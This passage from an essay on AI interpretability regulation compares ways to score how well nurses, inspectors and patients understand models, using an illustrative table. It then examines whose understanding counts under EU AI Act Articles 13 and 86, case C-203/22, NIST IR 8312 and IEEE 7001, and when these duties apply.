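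Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If every user answers the same questions, the regulator also knows how much better each person does with one model than with another. These differences are on the same scale for everyone, so it makes sense to average them. Users' clicks on the formula they find more interpretable don't provide such a scale, which is another reason for regulators to test understanding instead of asking for preferences.

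Cycles are also fairly rare with so few models. If three users ranked three models at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18. Real readers probably agree more than random rankings would, as the students who used ML-PIE did. More models would give more opportunities for a cycle.

With an odd number of users, majority voting can't produce a cycle if the users disagree along a single dimension. Suppose each user has an ideal formula length and finds a formula harder the further its length is from that ideal. Of any three formulas, the one of middle length is then nobody's last choice. In the example above, each model is somebody's last choice, so the users must disagree about more than length.

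Even when majority preferences don't form a cycle, the model most readers prefer can be hard for others to understand. Regulators will probably face this problem more often than cycles.

### Separate scores, a minimum or an average

The next table gives invented results for nurses, inspectors and patients who all answer the same questions. The three groups rank the models in the same orders as the three users above.

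| Share of correct answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Inspectors | 55% | 85% | 75% |
| Patients | 65% | 50% | 70% |
| Average of the groups | 70% | 72% | 68% |
| Lowest group | 55% | 50% | 60% |

A regulator who publishes a separate score for each group doesn't have to say which model is best overall. A hospital that wants a model for its nurses can choose A. The regulator should fix the list of groups in advance, or companies will report only the groups for which their models scored well. Each score is still an average, so some nurses may do better with B.

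If the regulator requires at least 60% from every group, only C passes. This protects patients and inspectors, but the nurses, who may use the model every day, do 30 points worse than they would with A. Each group the regulator adds makes it more likely that no model will pass. A good model also becomes more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing the test with any one group, it has a 40% chance of failing with at least one of ten.

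B has the best average but is the worst model for patients. The regulator could show this by reporting how much each group loses compared with its best model, which is 20 points for patients and 10 for nurses. A hospital would then know whom the choice harms, but that doesn't help the patients. The ranking also depends on how much weight each group gets in the average. A comes first if nurses count twice, and C comes first if patients count three times.

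Each method selects a different model from the same results, so the regulator has to decide what the score is for. If every affected person has a right to an explanation, a minimum works better than an average, because nurses' good results don't make up for patients' poor ones. A hospital could then use the nurses' scores to choose among the models that pass.

When different people have to understand the same decision, it is safer to use one model and present it differently to each of them. If a nurse decides with model A and the patient gets an explanation based on model C, that explanation may be false. Personal models could also lead to unequal treatment. Two models that each classify 90% of 1,000 loan applicants correctly can disagree about as many as 200 of them, so an applicant's result could depend on which model the clerk finds easier to read.

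### Who the reader is in five official texts

*Article 13* and *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act concern how well people understand AI systems. The European Commission publishes both in a version that includes the amendments of July 2026. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question under data-protection law in case C-203/22 (2025).

Two other texts are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips and colleagues, 2021, NIST IR 8312). IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems.

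| Text | Reader | What the reader should get | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation or professional using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output | Accuracy, but not understanding |
| Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation | Nothing |
| C-203/22 | A person subject to an automated decision | An intelligible account of how their data led to the result | Nothing |
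| NIST IR 8312 | Whoever the explanation is for | An explanation they can understand | No fixed measure |
| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, each assessed separately | Transparency at a level from 0 to 5 | Whether the system has certain features |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or school admissions, to make them transparent enough for "deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses a system under its authority, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In a hospital, the deployer is usually the hospital itself, but its staff have to interpret the output. Article 13 doesn't specify whether the average nurse has to understand it or whether one trained expert is enough.

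The instructions for a high-risk system must include its level of accuracy and the metrics used. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for the particular groups of people it is used on. No similar requirement covers how well the people who read its output understand it. A provider may therefore have to disclose that a hiring system is less accurate for older applicants, but not that half of recruiters misread its scores.

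Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The person reading the explanation could be a statistician or someone with no mathematical training. Since the right concerns one decision, they don't need to understand the whole model.

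BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could test whether explanations do this by giving people explanations of several decisions, some based on a mistake such as the wrong income, and counting how many mistakes they find.

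The Court of Justice came close to stating such a purpose in C-203/22. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result, partly so that she could challenge that result. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

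A complete printout of a model's weights would meet Hempel's standard for an explanation but clearly not the Court's. However, the judgment does not settle whose understanding counts when customers differ. EU data-protection authorities had already given an answer in their 2018 guidelines on transparency, which define information as intelligible if an average member of the intended audience can understand it. The guidelines also suggest testing whether information is intelligible on panels of users. This amounts to a separate measure for each group, though the guidelines set no pass mark.

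NIST is more explicit about differences between readers. Under its "meaningful" principle, the intended recipients of an explanation should be able to understand it. Phillips and colleagues note that developers and users may need different explanations, and that people's knowledge and experience affect what they find meaningful. They say that work on measuring this is unfinished and will require methods suited to different audiences. NIST treats accuracy as a separate principle, so an explanation could be meaningful to its recipients and still misdescribe the system.

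IEEE 7001 comes closest to the option of separate scores. It sets levels of transparency for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 requires only a manual. Level 3 requires that the system can explain what it has just done when a user asks, and level 4 requires that it can also explain what it would do in another situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs. These levels are easy to audit because an assessor only has to check whether a feature is present. But a system could reach level 3 even if few of its users understood its answers.

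The standard also shows that regulators can use one procedure for everyone without requiring that all users see the same explanation. Any assessor can check whether a system adapts its explanations to the user.

A common measure may work best when the readers are auditors, because a regulator can choose and train them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office can order some companies to explain their systems and can appoint independent experts to help it. These experts can ask further questions if an explanation is unclear. But their understanding does not show whether a patient would understand, so an auditor who certifies that patients can understand a model has to test this with patients.

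### Which duties apply now

As of October 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and most of their providers' and deployers' duties. As FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, which include many medical devices. (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

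From February 2025, employers had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the Omnibus, they must now take measures to support it, considering each employee's knowledge and experience, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Regulators therefore can't assume that everyone who uses a system has reached a common standard.

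Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Omnibus delayed rules in a different chapter but did not amend or postpone this article. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies them as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

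A second difficulty is that the Act will generally not cover high-risk systems already in use before the delayed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 even after December 2027. How courts will resolve either point is uncertain.

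The data-protection right that the Court interpreted in C-203/22 already applies to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, regardless of these dates. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

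The technical standards for high-risk systems could still introduce a measure of interpretability. The European Union postponed the rules partly because these standards were late. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the standards will create a "presumption of conformity" once they appear in the Official Journal, so authorities will presume that a company that follows them meets the corresponding duties. If a standard for Article 13 relied on limiting the number of terms, a company could gain this presumption without showing that any nurse understood its model. A standard that required tests on named groups of readers would cost more, but it would check what Article 13 is meant to achieve.
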